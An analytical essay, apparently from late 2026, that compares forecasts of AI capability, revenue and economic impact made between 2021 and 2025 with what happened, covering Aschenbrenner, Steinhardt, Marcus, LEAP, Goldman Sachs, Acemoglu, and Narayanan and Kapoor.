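Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimated that the computing power used for training was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result by about the same factor. Together these amount to about a tenfold gain each year. His best guess was a 100,000-fold gain over GPT-4 by the end of 2027, roughly as large as the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected further improvement from "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious handicaps, such as a model's inability to think for long before answering or to use a computer.

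Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Near the end of the same chapter he made the stronger claim that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", but he also saw a very real chance that progress would stall because developers were running out of text to train on. He put no probability on any of this. A critique in Lawfare noted that surveyed AI researchers gave even odds that work like theirs would be automated by 2060, so AGI could arrive a decade after Aschenbrenner's date and still come much earlier than they expected.

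Several people have since checked these claims. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compares *Situational Awareness* with events up to May 2026. Evidence on Steinhardt's guess about AI working without help comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) gives the spending figures.

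| Forecast | Made by | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of beating the median professor on five theorems | Steinhardt, June 2023 | 2030 | Open, though AI has since solved hundreds of open problems |
| Better than people at coding and hacking | Steinhardt | 2030 | Too vague to score |
| Several human-equivalent days of work without help | Steinhardt | 2030 | Reached on some programming tasks, but not reliably |
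| Five times human thinking speed (range 0.5 to 20) | Steinhardt | 2030 | Open |
| 1.8 million years of work from one training run's computing power | Steinhardt | 2030 | Open |
| 40% chance of assembling the model Ferrari | Steinhardt | 2030 | Open |
| GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, will fall "in the next generation or two" | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | About 2025 to 2026 | Met: the best score rose from about 60% to 94% |
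| Models will think for much longer before answering | Aschenbrenner | 2027 | Met within months, starting with OpenAI's o1 |
| About $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in a year | Aschenbrenner | 2026 | Exceeded |
| $100 billion a year in AI revenue at one big technology company | Aschenbrenner | Mid-2026 | Missed |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | Aschenbrenner | End of 2027 | Open, with no probability given |

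Steinhardt's "several days" for working without help is already too low or still too high, depending on how often the model has to succeed. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could sometimes solve 14 of the 19 METR programming tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, but it solved only four of them reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, which would take people weeks or months, but they worked from very precise specifications. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on easily checked software jobs that would take a person years, but that the jobs it could finish nine times in ten would take a person more like hours or days.

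Aschenbrenner's investment forecast was too low. He expected about $500 billion worldwide in 2026 and possibly more than $1 trillion in 2027. Axios reported in May 2026 that the biggest technology companies alone were on track to spend $700 billion that year.

He was too optimistic about when revenue would reach $100 billion, but almost exactly right about the growth rate. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later chapter, he started from reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled in six months, to $2 billion in February 2024. He extended this pace, with some rounding, to $100 billion by the middle of 2026 for a company such as Google or Microsoft. *How did Leopold do* (2026), an assessment that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote, called this his clearest miss. But at that pace, revenue would reach $64 billion in August 2026 and $100 billion only around December. According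 to Todd, the largest AI company, which was Anthropic rather than OpenAI, was at about $65 billion in September.

Dubach found that most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but his political ones had mostly failed so far. Aschenbrenner had expected the US government to take over the leading AI companies by 2027 or 2028, and by May 2026 no such takeover had begun. Dubach also thought that a careful reader of chip-industry reports could have worked out most of the successful forecasts.

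These essays show that trend extrapolation worked well from 2023 and 2024, but not what most people expected. To learn that, we need forecasts from people who weren't defending a thesis. Some of the most prominent opinion in 2024 was that the trend had already ended.

### The predicted plateau

No model clearly better than GPT-4 appeared in the year after its release. Aschenbrenner assumed that the next generation was still in training, but others thought the method was reaching its limits. In April 2024, Marcus plotted scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. The scores jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but barely rose in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. Scores near the top of a scale have little room to rise, so Marcus also looked at Connections, a New York Times word puzzle. Bright people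 score about 90% on it and the models scored far lower, but the latest gains were still modest.

In April, Marcus called the first graph only "tentative evidence" and wrote that the wall "may finally be approaching". By November, The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI's next flagship model, code-named Orion, showed smaller gains than its predecessors, a story that Futurism's *Road Block* and many others repeated. The investor Marc Andreessen had also said on a podcast that companies kept adding chips at the same rate without getting the same improvement. Marcus took this as proof in *CONFIRMED*. According to Mind Matters (2024), the heads of Microsoft and Google also acknowledged around then that gains were getting harder to find. Both had a financial interest in the opposite view, so we should take their statements seriously.

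These statements reflect less independent judgement than their number suggests. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* is a November 2024 analysis by a journalist who had made a similar prediction in June and acknowledged that Marcus's April post was one reason for it. The phrase in the title also came from Marcus, who used it in March 2022.

Gwern, a writer on AI, made the best reply in a comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (2024). Developers had known about the diminishing returns for years, had measured them, and had used them to plan their models. In a scaling law, error = a × C^(−b), where C is computing power. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in C removes about 11% of the remaining error. Every additional dollar buys less improvement than the one before, and this was as true in 2020 as in 2024. Progress continues if spending and efficiency keep multiplying,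 as Aschenbrenner assumed they would. Diminishing returns are therefore evidence of a plateau only if the gains are smaller than the scaling law predicts. Andreessen's remark suggested that they were, but he gave no measurements.

The forecast that AI capabilities would plateau soon proved wrong. OpenAI announced o3 less than six weeks after the *CONFIRMED* post, and scores have risen steeply since. Marcus's narrower claim, about scaling alone (adding data and computing power without fundamental changes in design), is harder to settle. Dubach notes that much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for its successes, rather than from larger versions of the original training. But Todd counts the original kind of training among four sources of progress that have all kept working.

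Marcus also predicted that price wars would keep revenue low, that profits would be hard to make, and that the financial bubble might burst quickly. He was wrong about revenue, which reached $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic combined by July 2026, and the bubble hasn't burst. He may yet be right about profits, since Axios was still warning in May 2026 that the spending might never pay off.

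### The bet on ten tasks

Ten days after the surge ended, Marcus agreed to a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Seven are within the reach of ordinary adults or experts, or are at least narrowly technical:

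- following the plot and the jokes of a new film
- answering questions about a new novel
- writing accurate short biographies
- learning almost any new video game within hours
- writing legal briefs without invented cases
- producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays that could win an Oscar, and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. Even if AI manages all seven on the list, Brundage still needs one of these three.

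If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's. On those terms, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thought he had at least a 20 in 22 chance of winning, or about 91%. Both men noted that the odds reflected Brundage's confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage only a 17% chance. They were more optimistic about the easier tasks, giving 99% to the novel and 90% to the proofs, though with a deadline of 2030.

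The bet has a year to run. A panel of judges will decide it, and may count a task as possible if it would take about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The word "reliably" could make the coding task harder for Brundage to win, given the gap that Redwood Research described between what AI can do sometimes and what it can do nearly always. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) also offers some evidence on creative work. Its author had set a goal for the year that AI would write a ten-hour text adventure game as good as a particular classic from a one-paragraph request. AI had clearly not met that goal by the middle of 2026. Brundage's best chance may be the Nobel task, if the judges accept a result such as the solution to the Millennium Prize problem as a scientific discovery.

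If Brundage loses, his implied probability of 91% will get a Brier score of 0.83, which would clearly show that he expected too much of AI despite knowing the field well. The Metaculus forecasters would score 0.03.

### Forecasts from 2025

Todd's claim that most people expected too little rests largely on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds of questions. The 339 experts included leading computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. The organisers also asked superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

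One question was about FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median expert expected the best AI score in 2030 to be 75%, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most and forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so AI passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

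Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts and expected slightly less progress overall. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed that by July. The forecasts were further off on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was well above the average in all three groups, but the score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on METR tasks that take a person three hours, a level it reached in April.

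Forecasters made smaller errors about the use of AI at work. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. For 2030, Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours, and the median member of the public expected 10%. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

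The experts disagreed widely. In 2025, with o3 already in public use, they still gave a slightly higher chance on average to the panel's slow scenario for 2030, in which AI levels off near its 2025 abilities (28%), than to its rapid scenario, which was the closest to what AI company leaders were predicting (23%).

### From 2025 back to 2023

Forecasters who were too cautious in 2025 may not have been too cautious in 2023. Todd gives two reasons for his own errors, and they have different implications for 2023. One is that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Forecasters in 2023 did not face that choice. If they had extended the 2023 trend perfectly, their forecasts would have been about right for 2024 and too low for 2026.

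Todd's other error could have happened in any year. He had not fully appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. If a score has gone from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who adds two points every six months expects 10% after another year and a half, while someone who keeps doubling expects 32%. Steinhardt had warned in June 2023 that intuition errs in this direction, so the error was probably common during the surge too.

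Steinhardt's essay also quotes two public Metaculus forecasts as they stood that month. Users expected AI to score 92% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, by 2025. A year later, when Aschenbrenner was writing, the best scores were already above 90%, so this forecast was about right or slightly late. Users' median year for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2028. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, AI reached gold level in 2025 and earned a perfect score in July 2026, so this longer-range forecast was about three years late. We would expect this pattern if forecasters in 2023 had understood the existing trend but missed the later acceleration. These forecasts are evidence from the surge, but two questions on school mathematics can't establish that explanation.

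The underestimates have continued into 2026. On 14 January, when the best model had a 50% success rate on tasks of about five hours, the METR researcher published forecasts for the year. Within weeks, the software forecasts felt "much too conservative" to the researcher. This is the second year the researcher's forecasts have been too low, though the evidence comes from one person who chose to write about a mistake.

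### How the examples were chosen

People remember Steinhardt's and Aschenbrenner's essays partly because their predictions have held up. Few people today would read a 2023 essay that extended a different trend and failed, so these two successes are weak evidence of how often extending trends works. LEAP is much less prone to this selection bias because its organisers chose the questions and recorded the forecasts in advance.

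Its questions about 2030 may still have the bias that Lehmann described, because a forecast for that year can already be shown to be too low but not yet too high. The forecasts for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, and those for the end of 2026 will be free of it within weeks. Most of the forecasts for these two dates that Todd discusses were also too low.

His own record is weaker evidence. Three of his five formal forecasts had ranges that included the actual result, and the other two were much too low. If he had no bias and his errors were independent, two misses would both be too low one time in four. But the two misses weren't independent, since both forecasts were of scores on difficult technical tests that the same new models took.

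The largest surprises also come from a narrow area, work that a computer can check. It can verify a proof or run a program, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts without asking a person to grade them. Steinhardt predicted in 2023 that mathematics would benefit most, for roughly this reason. Forecasters whose estimates were far too low on FrontierMath may have been about right on work that is harder to check.

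### Forecasts that came too early

Some enthusiasts did expect too much. *2025 in AI predictions* graded a list of forecasts for that year, including several made before it began. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof-checking program as competently as he could, and his company did not have one by then. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures (2026) estimated in February that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Todd put it at 70 to 90% in October. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also turn out to be too high, though it is the only one of his forecasts that might.

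Forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems were wrong in both directions. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one of the problems in 2025. The year ended without a solution, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.36. OpenAI's AI solved one about nine months later. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel on mathematics tests, had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. His Brier score is 0.86.

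## The view that test results and practical use must be judged apart

A third view, which accepts part of both complaints, is that people in 2023 and 2024 underestimated what AI models would score on tests and overestimated how soon the models would change work and the economy. The forecasts from 2025 fit the first claim better than the second. LEAP's experts underestimated both progress on FrontierMath and the use of AI at work, by years on the first and by much less on the second.

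### Capability, reliability and adoption

The best-known supporters of this view are the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. Their essay "AI scaling myths", of 27 June 2024, was mainly about capability. In the opening, quoted in *Problems with so-called AI scaling laws* (2024), they called the apparent predictability of scaling a misunderstanding of the research and saw signs that developers were already at the limit of high-quality training data. Its subtitle, as listed in *AI hype*, an archive page of their newsletter, is "Scaling will run out. The question is when." This was a misleading guide to the next two years, since scores soon rose steeply, but the forecast gave no date and so could not be proved wrong.

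Narayanan and Kapoor made their full argument about practical use in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It appeared four months after the surge ended, so it doesn't count as a forecast from the period. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They expect the economic effects to take decades.

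The argument depends on distinguishing three things. Capability is what a system can do at its best. Reliability is how often it does a task correctly in ordinary conditions. Adoption is how many people use it, and for how much of their work.

A system can be very capable and still too unreliable to use. Suppose an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, gets each step right 95% of the time. It will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% would look like a small improvement on a test of single steps, but the agent would then finish about 90% of these tasks without a mistake.

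Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic. It seemed accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is often a sign that the doctor has already spotted the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

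Even a reliable technology can take a long time to produce large gains. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners rebuilt the factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most of them used it so rarely that it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are a poor guide to practical use, because the easiest tasks to score are the least like professional work. GPT-4's bar exam result, for example, is weak evidence of whether it can practise law. They make the same objection to forecasting platforms, which need questions with clear answers. Metaculus users gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.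 A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on such questions without being able to predict when AI will replace accountants.

### What economists forecast

The most quoted economic forecast of the surge came from Goldman Sachs on 26 March 2023, twelve days after GPT-4's release. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that generative AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion. Using a US government database of tasks in more than 900 occupations, they judged 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity open to automation and assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level four on a seven-point difficulty scale. Under these assumptions, AI could do a quarter of current work in the United States and 18% worldwide.

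People who repeated the 7% figure often left out its timing. The forecast covers a ten-year period that starts only when about half of businesses have adopted the technology. With electric motors and personal computers, that point came about 20 years after the original breakthrough. Hatzius and colleagues also estimated that the technology could add between 0.3 and 3.0 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, with a central estimate of 1.5, and considered all these estimates too uncertain to include in the bank's main forecasts.

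Expectations about AI's economic effects became more specific in autumn 2023. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecast that AI would first have a measurable effect on US GDP in 2027 and would add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth by 2034.

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far smaller figure, which he explained to Nathan and Grimberg (2024) in *Gen AI*, Goldman's sceptical report of 25 June. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, and assumed that only 23% of those would be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Two experiments suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs on such tasks, which works out at 1.2% across all tasks. Because wages are only part of the cost of production, the gain in productivity comes to 0.66%. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% because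 some tasks are harder for AI to learn, and expected GDP to be about 0.9% higher after ten years.

In the same report, Goldman's Joseph Briggs forecast a 6.1% gain in US GDP by 2034. Briggs estimated that 25% of work was exposed to AI and Acemoglu estimated 20%, so they largely agreed about what AI would be able to do. Briggs traced more than 80% of the gap in their productivity estimates to different assumptions about how much of the exposed work would be cost-effective to automate and whether displaced workers would move into new and productive jobs. Briggs counted such moves in his estimate, and Acemoglu left them out.

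The weakest number in Acemoglu's calculation is the 23% of exposed tasks he assumes are worth automating. That figure comes from a study of computer vision, an older technology with different costs, and his result is directly proportional to it. If every exposed task were worth automating, his 0.66% would become 2.9%. That is still less than a third of Goldman's 9.2% for productivity, partly because the assumptions magnify one another's effects. Allowing for this, Briggs attributed about half of the gap between the two estimates to assumptions about which tasks are exposed to AI and worth automating, and a little over a quarter to workers moving into new jobs and tasks. No benchmark measures whether automation will be profitable or where displaced workers will go.

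Jim Covello, Goldman's head of equity research, was more sceptical than Acemoglu. Companies were about to spend $1 trillion on AI, and Covello asked what trillion-dollar problem it would solve. His team had found that AI could update their company models faster than a person but at six times the cost, and that even its summaries were often illegible. He guessed that investors might lose enthusiasm if important uses did not become clearer within 12 to 18 months.

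| Forecast | Made by | Main condition | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP 7% higher | Hatzius and colleagues, March 2023 | Ten years, starting when about half of businesses use AI | No fixed date | Open |
| First measurable effect on US GDP | Goldman Sachs, autumn 2023 | Wide adoption speeds up after 2025 | 2027 | Open |
| US GDP 0.9% higher | Acemoglu, 2024 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks | 2034 | Open |
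| US GDP 6.1% higher | Briggs, June 2024 | Workers move into new tasks | 2034 | Open |
| Investors may lose enthusiasm | Covello, June 2024 | No important uses appear | June to December 2025 | Too vague to score |

### The evidence from 2026

A quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The United States is therefore about halfway to the adoption level at which Goldman's ten-year forecast period begins, so it is too early to call the 7% forecast wrong.

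Individual workers have adopted AI more than their employers have, but many use it only lightly. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. Companies have also been slow to profit from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of respondents reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

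Acemoglu expected AI to affect 4.6% of work tasks by 2034, but it was already assisting with 5.7% at the end of 2025. This suggests that he underestimated how far AI would spread, although the two figures measure different things. He weighted tasks by their value and counted only those where AI was worth its cost, whereas people may use a chatbot for a task without saving any money.

Productivity statistics can't yet show how much difference AI has made. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This is faster than the 1.5% that Hatzius and colleagues gave in 2023 as the recent average, but it is at the low end of growth rates over the past two years, and nobody knows what it would have been without AI.

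GDP data through 2034 will help test only one of the two forecasts. Briggs's 6.1% averages about 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year, and Acemoglu's 0.9% averages about 0.09. If other causes move growth up or down by one point in a typical year, a ten-year average will still be off by about 0.3 points (1/√10). An effect of 0.6 points would probably be visible against that noise, but 0.09 would look the same as zero. GDP is also a poor test because it rises during data centre construction, whether or not anyone puts the centres to good use.

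Judging by personal computers, productivity gains from AI may also take a long time to appear. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Elsie Peng's analysis of how computers affected productivity in different industries. They were a slight drag for four years, gave statistically significant gains only after eight, and had their greatest effect, about 0.6 percentage points, in year twelve. If AI follows the same timeline from ChatGPT's release, the first clear gains will come in 2030 and the peak in 2034. Companies had to spend at least $1.70 on software, data and reorganisation for every dollar of computer hardware, and they seem to be reorganising more slowly for AI. If Peng's comparison holds, Goldman's forecast of a measurable effect in 2027 will be about three years too early.

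The clearest effect on jobs so far is among the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. Lichtenberg reports that a tracker covering 4.6 million workers shows employment in the same age group falling by more than 4% a year in exposed occupations. These differences don't prove that AI is the cause, since technology companies also cut back when borrowing is expensive. Even if AI is the whole cause, losses of this size are far from the end of programming as a profession, which Emad Mostaque had predicted for 2028.

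Revenue is the exception, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $100 billion a year is already more than superforecasters expected. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), George Lee, co-head of the bank's research institute, estimated that the AI model companies took about three years to reach revenue that took cloud computing companies 15 or more. Revenue shows that customers think the product is worth paying for, which is better evidence of practical use than a test score, but it doesn't show that they are right. According to Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026), most businesses have had no return on their AI spending yet.

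This evidence supports only part of the third verdict. The economy has changed slowly, but the economists who put dates on their forecasts during the surge expected that. Goldman expected nothing measurable before 2027, and Acemoglu expected very little even by 2034. Briggs repeated in Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* that large gains would not come until companies used AI in their regular work. The people who expected too much too soon were mainly executives like Mostaque, along with readers who took a figure for a later decade as a forecast for this one.

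### Software engineering

Programming is a hard case for Narayanan and Kapoor because high scores there quickly led to wide use. In 2024 Covello thought AI had shown the most promise in making existing work such as coding more efficient, but noted that estimates of the improvement had been falling. Two Goldman Sachs fund managers were convinced that more profound uses would follow, but thought the spending made sense only if they did. "If this ends up just doing coding and customer service, we're massively overspending," one of them said in the bank's *Will the $1 trillion of generative AI investment pay off?*. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI excelled at self-contained coding problems, while its effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest.

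That changed within a year. In February 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped to found OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", and that this was already disrupting how programmers worked (quoted in Willison, 2026). Lee also dates the take-off to the end of 2025.

These dates only partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI's o3 scored well on SWE-bench Verified in December 2024, yet by Karpathy's account another year passed before agents were good enough to rely on. Anyone who had taken the score as a measure of usefulness would have expected too much of 2025. But Karpathy attributes the change to the models, which had become better at staying coherent and persisting through long tasks. Once they were reliable enough, programmers changed their habits in about two months. For programmers, the main obstacle had been the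 technology, and wide use followed the high score by about one year, rather than the decades that the historical examples had suggested.

Programming may be the easiest case for AI adoption. Lee called it probably the best application for AI because a computer can check the results, and expected other fields to be harder. Programmers also work entirely on computers, need no regulator's approval to try a new tool, and can often fix its mistakes. The speed of adoption in programming is therefore closer to an upper limit for other professions than to a typical case, and accountants and nurses could still take decades to adopt AI.

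Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, answer that wide use has not led to mass layoffs. They divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result. AI has compressed the middle stage, but they think better models alone will not be enough to automate the other two. This claim differs from the one about modest effects, which events had overtaken, but it isn't new. In 2025 they had already written that AI mostly helps professionals and seldom replaces them. The evidence on layoffs so far supports their view.

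### When the distinction becomes an excuse

Weak economic effects can be stronger evidence against some forecasts of AI capability than against others. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has reached a certain level, and then learns that productivity has barely moved in four years. If the level is "passes professional exams", adoption is slow enough that this result has perhaps a 90% chance if AI has reached the level, and a 100% chance if it hasn't. The probability that AI has reached the level then falls only to 47%. If the level is "does every job better and more cheaply than people", the result has perhaps a 10% chance if AI has reached it, and the probability falls to 9%.

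Jensen Huang's forecast was about test results, so GDP figures are hardly evidence for or against it. The AI Impacts definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) concerns practical use because it includes cost. Someone who claimed that HLMI had arrived years ago could not blame an unchanged economy on businesses being slow to adopt it.

Both enthusiasts and sceptics can use the distinction to excuse failed predictions. An enthusiast who was wrong about jobs can say that the AI was capable but companies were slow, and a sceptic who was wrong about capability can say that it was never the issue. Covello has come close to this. In 2024 he said that AI could not justify its cost because it wasn't designed to solve complex problems. In May 2026 he wrote that "model capability is not what’s holding back successful enterprise use cases", and blamed badly organised data and the cost of running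 the models. He listed what he had gotten wrong, including how many consumers would use AI and how much companies would invest. But his doubts about the returns had grown, even though one of his main reasons for them no longer applied. His interviewer also pointed out that he had given AI 18 months to two years in 2024 and was now giving it another two.

Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to accuse of this because they also reject evidence in their favour. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, and some concluded that the two had been right. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that these people might have misunderstood the thesis, which isn't about how good any one model is. This is consistent, but it means that their view can be tested only by the effects of models, which they expect to take decades.

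They have since said more about what would prove them wrong. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself. He argued that even then, nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but still expected people and organisations to set the pace more than the technology does. An exception for self-improving AI is reasonable if they say in advance how to recognise it. Otherwise they could call any rapid change the exception.

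*AI is not normal technology*, a critique of their view, argues that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but disputes their predictions about AI's ability to forecast events and persuade people. Those predictions concern capability, and researchers can test them long before 2035.

Judging test results and practical use separately is fair when a forecaster says beforehand whether a prediction concerns capability, reliability or adoption, and gives a threshold and a date. Mostaque's prediction that there will be no programmers in 2028 meets most of this standard. Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted the opposite, though without a date. They will find it hard to explain if half of all programming jobs disappear by the end of 2028, and Mostaque will have been wrong if most programmers still have jobs then, however well models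 score on tests.

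## Benchmark forecasts against actual scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores usually meet that standard, because they name a test, a date and a number. They cover only capability, but they can be checked much more fairly than the statements of executives and critics. Most were made before ChatGPT, however, and serve only as a baseline. The largest set made during the surge dates from its last three weeks.

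### Hypermind's forecasts in 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid for a contest on Hypermind, where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two were MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Of the other two, one tested whether a program could recognise actions in short videos, and the other tested whether it could classify images that someone had altered to fool it.

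| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that forecasters had given a 90% chance of containing them. On four independent questions, calibrated forecasters would have two or more such misses about one time in 19. Progress on the altered images was slower than forecast, however, so the errors went in both directions.

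The MATH forecast was by far the least accurate. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast. Google's model Minerva then reached 50.3%, about three years ahead of the forecast. Google published the score on 30 June 2022, the day the first question resolved. If Google had published a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the 2022 forecast would have been too high. The forecasters still underestimated progress, because their 2023 forecast would have been far too low either way, but the size of the error in a single year depends heavily on the resolution date when scores rise in jumps.

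Low pay and poor tools explain only part of the error. The prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the score would exceed 50.3% even by then.

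### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters, and said he would have too. So in July 2022 he published his own predictions for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. He and his research group spent an hour on them.

To forecast the MATH score, Steinhardt's group started from the past rate of progress, about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken the score to 85% in a year. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big jump, so they assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. They then listed specific ways to improve Minerva, such as training it on more mathematics or choosing better among its attempted answers, and estimated that these would also bring the score to about 71%. They gave a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. Steinhardt finally raised his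 median forecast to 73% because Metaculus users were forecasting 74%.

The MATH result was 69.6%, at Steinhardt's 41st percentile. His median for MMLU was 82%, and GPT-4's record score fell at his 66th percentile. Hypermind's medians when he wrote were lower, at 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU. Steinhardt had pointed out that the MMLU figure looked too low, since combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. The MMLU result fell far outside the range of Hypermind's final forecast, as it had the year before.

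The percentile for the MATH result depends on Steinhardt's decision to exclude a higher score. The OpenAI paper that set the record also reported a score about ten points higher, using a better way of choosing among answers, but he excluded it because the method used training data that the rules did not allow. Including it would have put the result close to the 70th percentile of his forecast. Steinhardt was judging his own forecast, an arrangement he had called "a bit sketchy" in advance.

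On this evidence, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt as the best calibrated and Hypermind's forecasters as the furthest off. The ranking is fair for those two questions, but two outcomes near the middle of a forecast aren't enough to show that a forecaster is well calibrated.

Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and the question resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

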